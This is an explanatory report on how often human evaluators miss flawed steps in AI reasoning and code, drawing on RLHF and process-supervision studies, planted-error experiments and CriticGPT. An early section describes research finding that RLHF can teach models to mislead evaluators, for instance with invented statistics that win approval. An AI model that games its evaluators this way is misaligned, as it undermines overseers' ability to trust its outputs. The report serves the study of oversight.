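# How often human evaluators miss the flawed step in AI reasoning

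## What counts as a miss and how the rate is calculated

A reasoning chain, or chain of thought, is the series of steps a language model writes out before it answers a problem. Evaluators are people who judge whether an output or one of its steps is correct, and they include paid annotators, programmers and physicists. A miss occurs when an evaluator accepts a flawed output or reads past the flaw without flagging it. The miss rate is the share of flawed outputs that evaluators let through. Two miss rates are comparable only if the researchers asked for the same judgement and divided by the same total, and often they did not.

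### Why people rate reasoning

Much of the rating people do is for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Next, they collect people's preferences among outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score well with the reward model. RLHF, which became famous with ChatGPT, is now one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

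When developers train a model on human ratings, evaluators' misses can affect what it learns. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the true reward (whether the output is correct), the human reward (whether a person with limited time approves it) and the training reward (how highly a reward model that imitates such people scores it). Training directly optimises only the training reward. If evaluators tend to approve wrong answers that quote impressive statistics, the reward model learns the same tendency, and training then favours impressive statistics, true or invented. Developers who check progress by collecting more human ratings will see approval rise whether or not correctness does. Random misses would mostly add noise, but misses that follow a pattern push the model towards the kinds of errors evaluators approve. Wen and colleagues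 found more misses after such training.

A rating of a whole output gives one verdict on what may be a long argument. Process supervision instead labels each step, while outcome supervision uses only the final result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of the two on a natural-language task, and it used grade-school problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to harder problems. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers used the labels only up to the first incorrect step.

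Human labels of this kind are expensive, and much later work tries to do without them. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of automated and mixed methods, which often use human labels as starting data or as a standard for comparison. Automatic step labels can still be worse than human ones, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). The reliability of human labels therefore matters even when no person rates the training data.

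### Three tasks that look like one

Checking a solution can mean judging whether the final answer is correct, judging whether the reasoning contains any error, or identifying the step that contains the first error. The last task is called localization.

An invented example shows how far the tasks can come apart. A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each, burns 3 rolls in all and sells the rest for $2 apiece. How much money does he take? A model writes:

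1. 4 × 6 = 24, so he bakes 24 rolls.
2. 24 − 3 = 22, so he has 22 rolls to sell.
3. 22 × 2 = 42, so he takes $42.

The answer is right, since 21 rolls at $2 each bring in $42, but steps 2 and 3 are both wrong and their errors cancel. Three people check the reasoning. Anna accepts it because $42 matches the answer key. She is right about the answer but misses the errors. Ben flags the reasoning because he believes the baker burned three rolls on every tray. He is right that it contains an error, but his reason is false. Carla flags step 3 because 22 × 2 is 44. She has found a real error but not the first one, so a study that scores whether evaluators locate the first error would mark her wrong. A study that records only "error" or "no error" would credit both Ben and Carla, so its detection rate can overstate how many errors the evaluators found.

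Mistakes that cancel out are only one way a solution with a wrong step can still reach the right answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives the example of a model that computes x = −5 instead of x = 5 when the question asks only for the absolute value of x. It also describes "miracle steps", where a confused derivation jumps without justification to the correct expression.

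Solutions that reach the correct answer despite a faulty step are more common on harder problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts annotate solutions from twelve open models of that period. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a faulty step on grade-school problems and 51.8% did on the hardest of the four sets, which draws on olympiad-level mathematics. Newer models still produce such solutions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 237 solutions that three frontier models wrote to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard test questions. Of the 154 with a correct answer, 24 contained an error. Most of those errors were minor, because the model corrected them, made them in a side remark, or made them in a calculation that did not affect the requested result. The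 argument for the correct answer failed in only two solutions.

Whether those minor slips count depends on how a study defines an error. Yeadon and colleagues define the first error step as the first to contain a false statement about the question, the science behind it or an earlier part of the chain. A false claim counts even if the model later repairs it, but trying an approach and dropping it does not, and neither does leaving out a proof. In ProcessBench, a missing justification can be an error if it affects the solution's validity. Uesato and colleagues asked for the first "major mistake", meaning a step that is incorrect or one after which the model could not reach the solution without undoing it. Overlooking a gap in a proof can therefore count as a miss under the ProcessBench rule but not under Yeadon and colleagues' rule.

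The focus is on the first error because annotators have no clear way to label the steps that follow it. If a model calculates x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra after that may be valid and still lead to a wrong answer.

### The rates

Once every output has a reference label, the verdict that researchers treat as true, a yes-or-no judgement can turn out in four ways. The evaluator flags a flawed output (a detection) or accepts it (a miss), and accepts a sound output or flags it (a false alarm). The usual measures follow from these counts:

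- miss rate = flawed outputs accepted ÷ all flawed outputs
- detection rate = 1 − miss rate
- false alarm rate = sound outputs flagged ÷ all sound outputs
- balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false alarm rate) ÷ 2
- d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The detection rate also goes by the names sensitivity, recall and hit rate, and specificity is one minus the false alarm rate.

A miss rate means little without the false alarm rate, because an evaluator who flags everything misses nothing. One of the models that Yeadon and colleagues tested as checkers flagged 97% of the flawed solutions but also 92% of the sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.525, where guessing gives 0.5. People show the same pattern in milder form. In *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024) had 44 fingerprint examiners and 44 novices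 decide whether pairs of prints came from the same finger. The experts missed 23% of true matches and the novices 30%, a modest difference. But the novices also declared a match on 52% of the pairs that did not match, compared with 12% for the experts.

The sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime") comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well a reader can tell two things apart from how readily they raise an alarm. The calculation assumes that each chain gives the reader some impression of wrongness, and that the reader flags the chain if the strength of that impression exceeds a threshold t. Measured in standard deviations, that strength follows a bell curve centred on 0 for sound chains and one of the same width centred on d′ for flawed chains. The function z, the normal quantile, converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Under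 these assumptions, z(false alarm rate) equals −t and z(detection rate) equals d′ − t, so subtracting the first from the second gives d′. A reader who becomes more suspicious lowers t, which raises both rates but leaves d′ unchanged. On the pooled fingerprint counts, d′ is about 1.9 for the experts and 0.5 for the novices.

Balanced accuracy and d′ can rank evaluators differently. An evaluator who detects 80% of flaws with a 20% false-alarm rate has a balanced accuracy of 0.80 and a d′ of 1.68. Another, who detects 60% with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a lower balanced accuracy (0.775) but a higher d′ (1.90). The d′ index also depends on the two curves having equal width, and it becomes infinite when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, which happens often in small studies. One standard correction, which Robson and colleagues use, replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where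 n is the number of flawed or of sound items.

A study also needs a rule for counting undecided evaluators. Wen and colleagues asked for confidence on a five-point scale from 0% to 100% and counted only values above 50% as approval, so an answer of 50% on a wrong output did not count as a miss. Lightman and colleagues used a neutral label that researchers can later treat as positive or negative. Robson and colleagues recommend recording inconclusive answers separately.

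The term "false positive" is confusing because its meaning depends on what the researcher treats as the positive finding. Wen and colleagues treat "this output is correct" as the positive verdict, so their false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people approve, which is a miss rate. They calculate it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Yeadon and colleagues treat the presence of an error as the positive finding, so their false positive is a sound solution flagged as flawed, which is a false alarm. In mathematics research, the term often describes the solution itself. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) use it for a correct answer with flawed reasoning, and divide the number of such solutions by the number of all solutions with correct answers. Their rate measures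 how models behave, not how often people miss errors. To avoid this ambiguity, the following sections use "miss" and "false alarm", whatever terms the original papers use.

### Why accuracy hides the miss rate

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, depends on how many of the reasoning chains are flawed. For example, a hypothetical evaluator reviews 100 chains at a time, missing 40% of the flawed ones and wrongly flagging 10% of the sound ones.

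| Flawed chains among the 100 | Misses | False alarms | Her accuracy | Accuracy of accepting everything | Flawed share of the chains she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 5 | 75% | 50% | 31% |
| 20 | 8 | 8 | 84% | 80% | 10% |
| 10 | 4 | 9 | 87% | 90% | 5% |

Her accuracy rises from 75% in the first row to 87% in the last, although she reads no better. When 10 of 100 chains are flawed, someone who accepts every chain unread is more accurate than she is, at 90%, but has a miss rate of 100%. Her balanced accuracy is 75% in every row. The last column matters to anyone relying on her approvals, and it cannot be calculated from the miss rate without knowing how common flaws are.

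The example assumes that her habits stay fixed as flaws become rare, but people's habits may change. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that miss rates in visual search, the task of baggage screeners and radiologists, can rise from 10% to 30% or 40% when targets become scarce. The rise occurs mainly because searchers adopt a stricter threshold for saying that a target is there, while d′ changes little. Reading an argument differs from scanning an image, so the effect may be smaller or larger for arguments. Still, an experiment in which half the chains are flawed could understate how often people miss flaws when only one chain in fifty is flawed.

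### Where the reference labels come from

Every rate above is calculated as if the reference labels were correct. The easiest source of labels is an answer key, but a key covers only the conclusion, so the baker's chain would be labeled sound. The key's conclusion can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or unphysical. An evaluator who rightly rejects a model's answer that matches an incorrect reference answer is recorded as raising a false alarm.

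Researchers check programs by running tests. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed every test in the benchmark, an average of 34 per problem. Tests cannot cover everything a program might do. In the same study, some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests that evaluators wrote themselves and failed only on the benchmark's larger set. Presumably a few wrong programs pass the benchmark's tests too, and an evaluator who spots the bug in one of them is recorded as raising a false alarm.

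When researchers plant an error in a chain of reasoning, they know which step is flawed. But the chain may already have contained an earlier error that nobody noticed, and planted errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own. The detection rate for planted errors may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for natural ones.

The remaining method is expert adjudication, in which several specialists read the chain and someone settles their disagreements. It is the only one of these methods that can label natural errors in free-form reasoning, but the specialists can miss errors too, just like the evaluators being graded. For ProcessBench, annotators with doctoral-level mathematics became hesitant on the harder problems until the researchers gave them reference solutions. The team kept a solution only if three annotators out of at most five agreed, and discarded about 30%, so miss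 rates on the remaining solutions describe the clearer cases. In the physics study, the lead author settled the label for 16 of the 24 solutions that combined a right answer with an error. Knowing the right answer may also have led the labellers to overlook subtle errors in solutions that reached it.

Wrong labels distort the miss rate most when there are few flawed outputs. In the last row of the table, the evaluator missed 4 of 10 flawed chains. If one of those four was actually sound but mislabeled as flawed, she missed 3 of 9, and her miss rate falls from 40% to 33%.

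## Readers looking for errors planted in short reasoning chains

To measure how often readers miss errors, a researcher can take a correct reasoning chain, put an error in one step and count the readers who notice it. Three research groups did this with short chains in 2025 and 2026. A fourth group gave readers short chains containing natural errors, the kind that models make on their own. Miss rates in the four studies range from about 6% to 61%. The kind of error, the look of the page and the task setup each explain some of that spread.

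### Missing premises and false statements

The largest of these experiments, *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), recruited 800 online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to evaluate a model's moral reasoning. GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model, wrote the reasoning chains, and a newer model and two human annotators checked that they were sound. The researchers then left about a quarter of the chains clean and planted one error in each of the others. Each worker saw one case, consisting of an image, a short description of a social situation, the step-by-step reasoning, and the model's verdict on whether the act was morally acceptable. Workers then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

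The planted errors were of three kinds. For example, an image might show a man cutting the lock off a bicycle. The original chain has three steps: he is cutting a lock; people do not usually cut their own locks, so the bicycle probably belongs to someone else; and taking another person's property is wrong. An omission deletes the middle step and edits the remaining text so that it still reads smoothly. A contradiction reverses the middle step, so that the bicycle is his own, but keeps the conclusion that he is doing wrong. A hallucination adds something the image does not show, such as a woman shouting at him to stop.

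| Chain | Workers who flagged an error | Miss rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% (false alarms) | – | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 60.6% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 31.0% | 1.51 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 33.7% | 1.44 |

The d′ values come from applying the formula given earlier to the flagging rates. For omissions, z(0.394) − z(0.155) = −0.27 + 1.02 = 0.75. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, these values imply that people shown a clean chain and a flawed one side by side would correctly pick the flawed one about 70% of the time for omissions and about 85% for the other two kinds, compared with 50% by guessing. Each worker judged only one chain, so the values describe the workers as a group. If some workers are much more suspicious than others, pooling their answers makes d′ look smaller than it is for a typical worker.

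Omissions are hard to notice because the reader has to work out what the argument needs and then see that it is missing, whereas a contradiction or an invented detail gives the reader a particular phrase to object to. Park and colleagues also raise a less worrying explanation. People often leave obvious premises out of arguments, and listeners supply them without effort. A worker who read the bicycle example without its middle step may have filled it in and reasonably answered that the reasoning contained no error. Some of the 61% would then reflect disagreement about what counts as an error, much like that over gaps in proofs.

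People do not always miss omissions more often than other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This is only a weak counterexample, because the messages were not reasoning chains and the physicians missed most errors of both kinds. Still, it suggests that the large gap in the moral task may not appear in other tasks.

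The wording of the question may affect detection too. Park and colleagues also tested models as checkers. Given the same general question as the workers, a model flagged 31% of omissions and 20% of clean chains (d′ = 0.35). When its instructions defined the three error types, it flagged 79% of omissions and still 20% of clean chains (d′ = 1.65). Telling it to look specifically for missing premises raised detection to 90% but raised false alarms to 50%, so d′ fell to 1.28. Nobody has run the same comparison on the human readers. If definitions helped people even half as much, the 61% miss rate would reflect the vague question as much as the readers' ability.

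### Verdicts, tone and trust

The researchers drew the scenarios from a benchmark and paired each with two verdicts, one that matched the benchmark's label and one that did not. The label records a consensus of annotators, so most workers presumably found the mismatched verdict harder to accept. The mismatched verdict made workers much more likely to flag the reasoning, whether or not it contained a planted error.

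| Chain | Flagged, verdict matches the label | Flagged, verdict does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

Workers who saw an unwelcome verdict raised more alarms but were no better at telling flawed reasoning from sound. They caught more of the flawed chains, but their false alarms on clean chains also rose, from 4% to 27%, and for omissions d′ fell from about 1.25 to 0.56. This suggests that they were not reading more carefully. Some of the 27% who objected to a "clean" chain may have been right, though, because a chain leading to the wrong moral verdict may well contain a bad premise that is neither an omission, a contradiction nor a hallucination.

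The first column matters more for anyone who relies on human checking. Readers are most likely to miss an error that supports a conclusion they already accept, and they missed about half of the contradictions and hallucinations.

Tone had a smaller effect. The researchers rewrote each chain in a hedged ("might", "possibly"), neutral, or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that") tone, with little change in length. Workers flagged 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. In a regression controlling for error type, confident wording cut the odds of a flag by about 39% compared with neutral wording. Confident wording had no measurable effect on agreement or trust.

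Park and colleagues' averages do not quite establish their conclusion that a confident tone suppresses error detection. They describe the three figures as averages over the three error types, but the flagging rates for those types average 58%, well above any of the three figures. The figures make sense only if they include the clean chains, which bring the overall average down to about 48%. A confident tone might therefore have made workers miss more errors, raise fewer false alarms, or both. The researchers report that the effect was largest for omissions, which suggests at least some extra misses. But workers may have left those errors unflagged because they had a higher threshold for objecting, rather than because they were less able to see the flaw.

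Workers who missed the error in a flawed chain trusted the model almost as much as workers who rated clean chains. They rated their trust at 3.12 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.23 for clean chains and 1.99 among workers who flagged the error. Agreement with the verdict followed the same pattern. This fits the idea that people lose trust only when they notice an error. But workers were not assigned to notice or miss errors, so the influence could run the other way. People who liked the verdict may have been less inclined to look for faults or report them.

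The share of workers who missed an error and also reported high agreement or trust is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. For omissions, the main text gives 27.5%, but an appendix using the same definition gives 42% for matching verdicts and 35% for mismatched ones, and any average of those two would be at least 35%. Both sets of figures show a much higher share for omissions than for the other two kinds of error.

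### The layout of the page

School arithmetic leaves readers less room than moral questions do to disagree about what a sound argument needs. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of word problems for schoolchildren. The solutions had four to seven steps. Each student judged ten of them, with no time limit, and identified the wrong step in any they called incorrect. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, one from each of nine categories that included miscalculations, wrong units, missing steps and invented facts.

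Each student saw all ten solutions in one of four layouts. One was ordinary text. The other three showed the problem and a summary of its quantities beside the solution, gave each variable its own colour and let the student step through the reasoning. Of these, one presented the steps as short blocks of text, one as lines of simplified code, and one as a graph with arrows linking each quantity to those calculated from it.

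| Layout | Correct verdicts | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

A student who marked all ten solutions "incorrect" without reading them would have scored 90%, more than the average in any of the four groups. Students also had to name the faulty step, which guards against that strategy. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. A balanced set covering all nine categories would have needed 18 solutions, and they feared that students would tire.

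The accuracy figures still put limits on the miss rate. Nine in ten solutions were flawed, so accuracy equals 0.9 × the detection rate + 0.1 × the share of sound solutions accepted. For plain text, if students accepted every sound solution, they detected (0.735 − 0.1) ÷ 0.9 = 71% of the errors. If they rejected every sound solution, they detected 0.735 ÷ 0.9 = 82%. The miss rate is therefore between 18% and 29% for plain text, and the same calculation gives between 5% and 16% for the graph. Because these ranges do not overlap, students who used the graph missed fewer errors however they judged the sound solutions. With plain text, students missed about one error in four or five, even though they were at university and were checking grade-school arithmetic with no time limit.

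Zhou and colleagues tested whether the four groups differed using a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares how the groups rank. They report the same result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for accuracy, finding the wrong step and time. Three different measurements are unlikely to produce identical results, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The pairwise results, which do differ from one another, support an advantage over plain text for all three interactive layouts in accuracy and in finding the step. They show no reliable difference in time, and none in accuracy among the interactive layouts. Since those three layouts share the summary, the colours and the side-by-side display, the graph itself may contribute little to the advantage.

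An appendix breaks accuracy down by the nine kinds of error, but only in a chart without printed values. It reports that layout made no significant difference for any single kind. This is weak evidence that layout doesn't matter, because each student saw each kind only once, giving about 31 judgements per kind in each layout. A sample that small would usually miss a real difference of 12 percentage points. The experiment therefore cannot confirm or refute the finding that omissions are especially hard to catch.

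A later experiment, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), seems at first to contradict the result on layout. Its 50 participants, recruited in university classes, checked reasoning by GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The chains averaged about four steps. The outputs came in six forms, including a bare answer, an ordinary step-by-step chain, a chain that first states a plan, and one that splits the problem into smaller questions. When participants pointed to a faulty step, they picked the right one in 21 of 22 cases for ordinary chains and in 12 of 21 for chains that began with a plan.

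The two experiments varied different things, however. Zhou and colleagues kept the steps the same and changed how the page displayed them. Lim and colleagues always showed a numbered list but used a different prompt for each form, which changed the wording and the steps themselves. A better display of the same argument may help readers even if extra planning text gets in their way. Participants did not seem to notice the difference, since 13 of 50 named the plan-first form as the most helpful overall and 11 named the ordinary chain. Lim and colleagues also stress that the more structured forms drew more false alarms, but the counts are very small, with 2 in 26 judgements for the ordinary chain and 5 in 24 for the subquestion form.

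Together, their participants flagged 163 of 173 flawed chains, a miss rate of 6%, and 32 of 227 sound ones, a false alarm rate of 14%. Two features of the design made the task easier than ordinary reading. Each person saw the same problem in all six forms, some flawed and some not, so a number that differed between versions could reveal an error. The researchers also counted "I cannot determine" as a flag. Many participants who sensed that something was wrong did not know where. They named the right step in 109 cases, which is 63% of all the flawed chains and 71% of the cases in which they named any step.

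That difference in denominators also affects the students' results. Zhou and colleagues do not make clear whether the 66.1% for plain text is a share of all flawed solutions or only of those that students had called incorrect. If it is the latter, students found the actual error in only about half of the flawed solutions.

### Highlights that the model chooses

The interactive layouts used colour to help readers follow quantities through a solution, but an earlier experiment with coloured highlights was less successful. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, prompted models to mark the key facts in a question and then the places in the answer that use them, so that answers would be easier to check. To test this, they gave each of 63 students ten answers to arithmetic or reading-comprehension questions, with a limit of two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong,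 with natural errors made by models from 2024. Some students saw the highlights, and the others saw the same answers without them.

| | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (miss rate) | 27.8% | 45.2% |
| Right answers rejected (false alarm rate) | 21.2% | 15.5% |
| d′ | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| Seconds per answer | 62.4 | 47.3 |

The highlights made students faster and more willing to accept what they read. If about half of the students saw each version, the rise in misses is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is probably real. The fall in false alarms is less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

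Part of the rise in misses may come from a scoring rule. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded the student as having judged the answer "incorrect", reasoning that a person who cannot verify an answer has little confidence in it. Running out of time therefore counted as detecting the error whenever the model's answer was wrong. Students without highlights took longer on average, so they probably gained more from this rule.

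The wrong answers that students accepted illustrate what they overlooked. In one, a football passage mentions two field goals in the fourth quarter and then, after some other plays, a third that ended the game. The model highlighted the first two and answered "two". In another, a youth club pays a fifth of the cost of a ¥420 festival, and the organiser already has ¥90. The model correctly calculated the club's share as ¥84 but did not subtract it, so it reported a shortfall of ¥330 instead of ¥246. In a third, the model gave 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097.

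The football example suggests why these highlights hurt while the colours in the interactive layouts did not. A model that overlooks a fact will not highlight it, so the highlights direct the reader to the same incomplete evidence the model used. In the arithmetic interfaces, every quantity in the problem had a colour and appeared in a summary, whether or not the solution used it correctly. This explanation fits both results, but neither experiment tested it, and the experiments also differed in their time limits and in the source of the errors.

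Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still help in practice, because models are usually right. They average the students' accuracy on right and wrong answers, weighted by how often a model gives each. On this measure, highlights improve overall accuracy whenever the model is right more than about 75% of the time. For a model that is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises from 78% to 82%. But the number of wrong answers that readers accept also rises, from 2.8 to 4.5 in every 100 answers they see. Whether the overall change is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. The calculation assumes that people who saw five wrong answers in every ten would behave the same way if only one in ten were wrong.

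### What a planted error can and cannot tell us

Planting errors lets researchers control how the chains differ. If they randomly assign readers to a correct chain or the same chain with a planted error, any difference in flagging rates must come from that change or from chance. They also know which step is wrong, so they can score whether readers find it without asking experts to agree on its location. Experiments with bugs planted in computer code rely on the same reasoning. Researchers lack this control with natural errors, because models tend to make them on harder or more confusing problems, which may also be harder for readers.

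Planting errors gives researchers less control in practice than in principle. In the moral experiment, each scenario received only one kind of error, so comparing omissions with contradictions also means comparing different scenarios. Two annotators reviewed 120 of the chains with planted errors and found the intended error in 95.8% and an unintended one in 3.3%. These rates are good, but they mean that a few of the "misses" were correct judgements.

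A planted error may also be easier to see than a natural one. When researchers reverse one step and leave the rest alone, the remaining steps still support the original conclusion, and the mismatch can reveal the error. When a model makes its own mistake, its later steps usually build on it, so they fit. The little evidence available does not show that readers miss far more natural errors than planted ones. Students reading plain text missed 18–29% of planted errors in school arithmetic and 28% of natural errors in a mixture of arithmetic and reading comprehension. This comparison is hard to interpret because only the students looking for natural errors had a time limit.

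Experiments with planted errors can't show how often each kind occurs naturally, because the researchers choose the mix. Park and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, look for errors in chains that six models had written about the moral scenarios. Omissions were by far the most common error, reported in roughly 56–68% of chains. But when the researchers repeated the exercise on 50 scenarios with GPT-5.2 as the writer, they found an error of any kind in only 23% of chains. These results are hard to reconcile unless the 56–68% figures are shares of all errors rather than of all chains. If most natural errors are omissions, an average over equal numbers of each kind of planted error understates how often readers would miss natural ones. Reweighting the moral experiment's results so that omissions make up 60% of errors, with the rest split evenly, raises the average miss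 rate from 42% to 49%.

### When flawed chains are rare

In all four studies flawed chains were far more common than most users of a current model would find them.

| Study | Errors | Share of judgements on flawed chains | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Planted | About 75% | 31–61%, by type of error | 15.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Planted | 90% | 18–29% (plain text), 5–16% (graph) | Not reported |
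| Lim and colleagues | Planted | 43% | 6% | 14% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Natural | About 50% | 28% (plain), 45% (highlighted) | 21% (plain), 15.5% (highlighted) |

Psychologists have mostly used visual search to study how a target's rarity affects detection. In a simulated baggage check described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards.

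The signal detection model can show roughly how an effect of this size would change the performance of people reading reasoning chains. If scarcity raises a miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40% while d′ stays fixed, the threshold must have risen by 0.76 to 1.03 standard deviations. In the moral experiment, the same shift would raise the miss rate from 31% to 60–70% for contradictions and from 61% to 85–90% for omissions. False alarms would fall from 15.5% to 2–4%. These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast, because none of these four studies varied the share of flawed chains.

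There is also good reason to doubt that the shift would always go in this direction. In many of the visual experiments, people learn after each decision whether they were right. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study in which volunteers judged images of skin lesions, compared conditions with and without this feedback. With feedback, people were less willing to report disease when it was rare, as expected. Without feedback, this effect disappeared, and the results tended slightly in the opposite direction.

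Psychologists call the opposite shift prevalence-induced concept change. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check identity documents, describes the standard demonstration. People sort dots into blue and purple, and when blue dots become rare, they begin to call some of the purplish ones blue. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* says that rarity can bias judgements in either direction, depending partly on feedback. A person who seldom meets a real error in a model's reasoning might start to object to clumsy wording or a skipped but obvious step. That reader would miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms.

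Which of the two applies to people who check AI reasoning probably depends on whether they later learn if their verdicts were right. A paid rater who labels chains for training often never does. More generally, as noted in the study of identity documents, nobody would need a human screener if the truth were already known. A programmer who runs the code or a student who hands in the homework does get some feedback, most of it confirming that the model was right. Such users seem more likely to develop the baggage screener's high threshold. They may also keep it for a while, since people in the skin-lesion study who had seen rare targets with feedback were more reluctant to report disease in the next set of images.

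One possible remedy for missed errors is to add flawed items to those that raters check. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one increased detection: short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, inserted among the ordinary trials. It also increased false alarms, which suggests that it made searchers more willing to report a target without making them better at recognizing one. For a team of raters, the equivalent would be occasional batches with many planted errors, followed by the correct answers. The drawback would be the time spent on sound chains that raters wrongly flag.

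The experiments also differ from everyday use in that all of them asked readers to look for an error. Most people who consult a model have no such instruction, and many may not read the reasoning at all, in which case they miss any flaw in it regardless of their d′. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) includes a survey of nine experienced users of reasoning models, eight of whom said they reviewed the models' reasoning sometimes or often. The researchers had sought out people who knew these models well, so the share among ordinary users is probably lower.

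## Programmers looking for planted bugs

Programmers can run a program as well as read it, which gives them an advantage over people who read moral arguments. The lines of a program depend on one another much as the steps of an argument do, so researchers can plant bugs in programs as they plant errors in arguments. Three groups published experiments of this kind in 2024 and 2025. Reviewers missed about 2% of the bugs in one experiment and half of the planted problems in another. In the third, run by OpenAI, they caught far fewer bugs than language models did.

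### How OpenAI planted the bugs and scored the reviews

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques of code. It was meant to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers for RLHF, so the team also measured how well those contractors did without it.

The programs came from ChatGPT's answers to ordinary requests. The researchers took the largest block of code from each answer in which at least half of the lines were Python. Most of the programs were short. Answers in the training data, which came from the same source, averaged fewer than 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), or a few dozen lines.

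A contractor then edited the code to introduce a subtle bug and wrote an explanation of it, as if he had found it in someone else's code. In one example, a function should return a list of n empty lists. The original creates n separate empty lists. The altered version, `[[]] * n`, creates one empty list and refers to it n times, so adding an item to one of the lists adds it to all of them. Printing the result doesn't reveal the bug, because both versions print the same output.

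Before submitting a bug, the contractor was supposed to run a model critic on the altered code three times and confirm that it missed the bug at least once. If the critic kept finding the bug, the contractor made the bug subtler. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce this rule strictly, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for themselves and for the models. They also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, which suggests the edits left no obvious trace.

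A second contractor reviewed the altered program and wrote a critique. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. They could also decline a task, but they declined only 4%, usually because the text was not in English or the task was broken. The median review took about fifty minutes.

Other contractors scored the critiques. Each saw four critiques of the same program side by side, along with the description of the planted bug, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They rated whether each critique pointed out that bug on a seven-point scale from "definitely missed" to "definitely included". Raters agreed more often on this question than on vaguer ones, such as whether a critique contained trivial complaints.

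This rule is stricter than a yes-or-no verdict, because a reviewer who rejected the program for some other flaw, real or imagined, would still have missed the planted bug. The score is therefore closer to a measure of localization than to the detection rates in the moral experiment, where any "yes" counted.

### Why the contractors caught fewer bugs than the models

McAleese and colleagues chart the share of planted bugs caught without printing the values, so their paper gives no exact human miss rate. They report that both CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Raters also preferred the models' critiques of these programs to the contractors' in more than 80% of comparisons. The researchers think some people could surely have beaten the models. But they describe the contractors as representative of the experienced people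 who produced ChatGPT's training data, and those people's misses affect what a model learns.

The researchers read the human critiques and named three causes for the shortfall, in order of importance: the contractors made fewer comments overall, they sometimes lacked knowledge a task required, such as familiarity with a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard to spot. The researchers did not list lack of time, and fifty minutes is a long time to spend on a few dozen lines.

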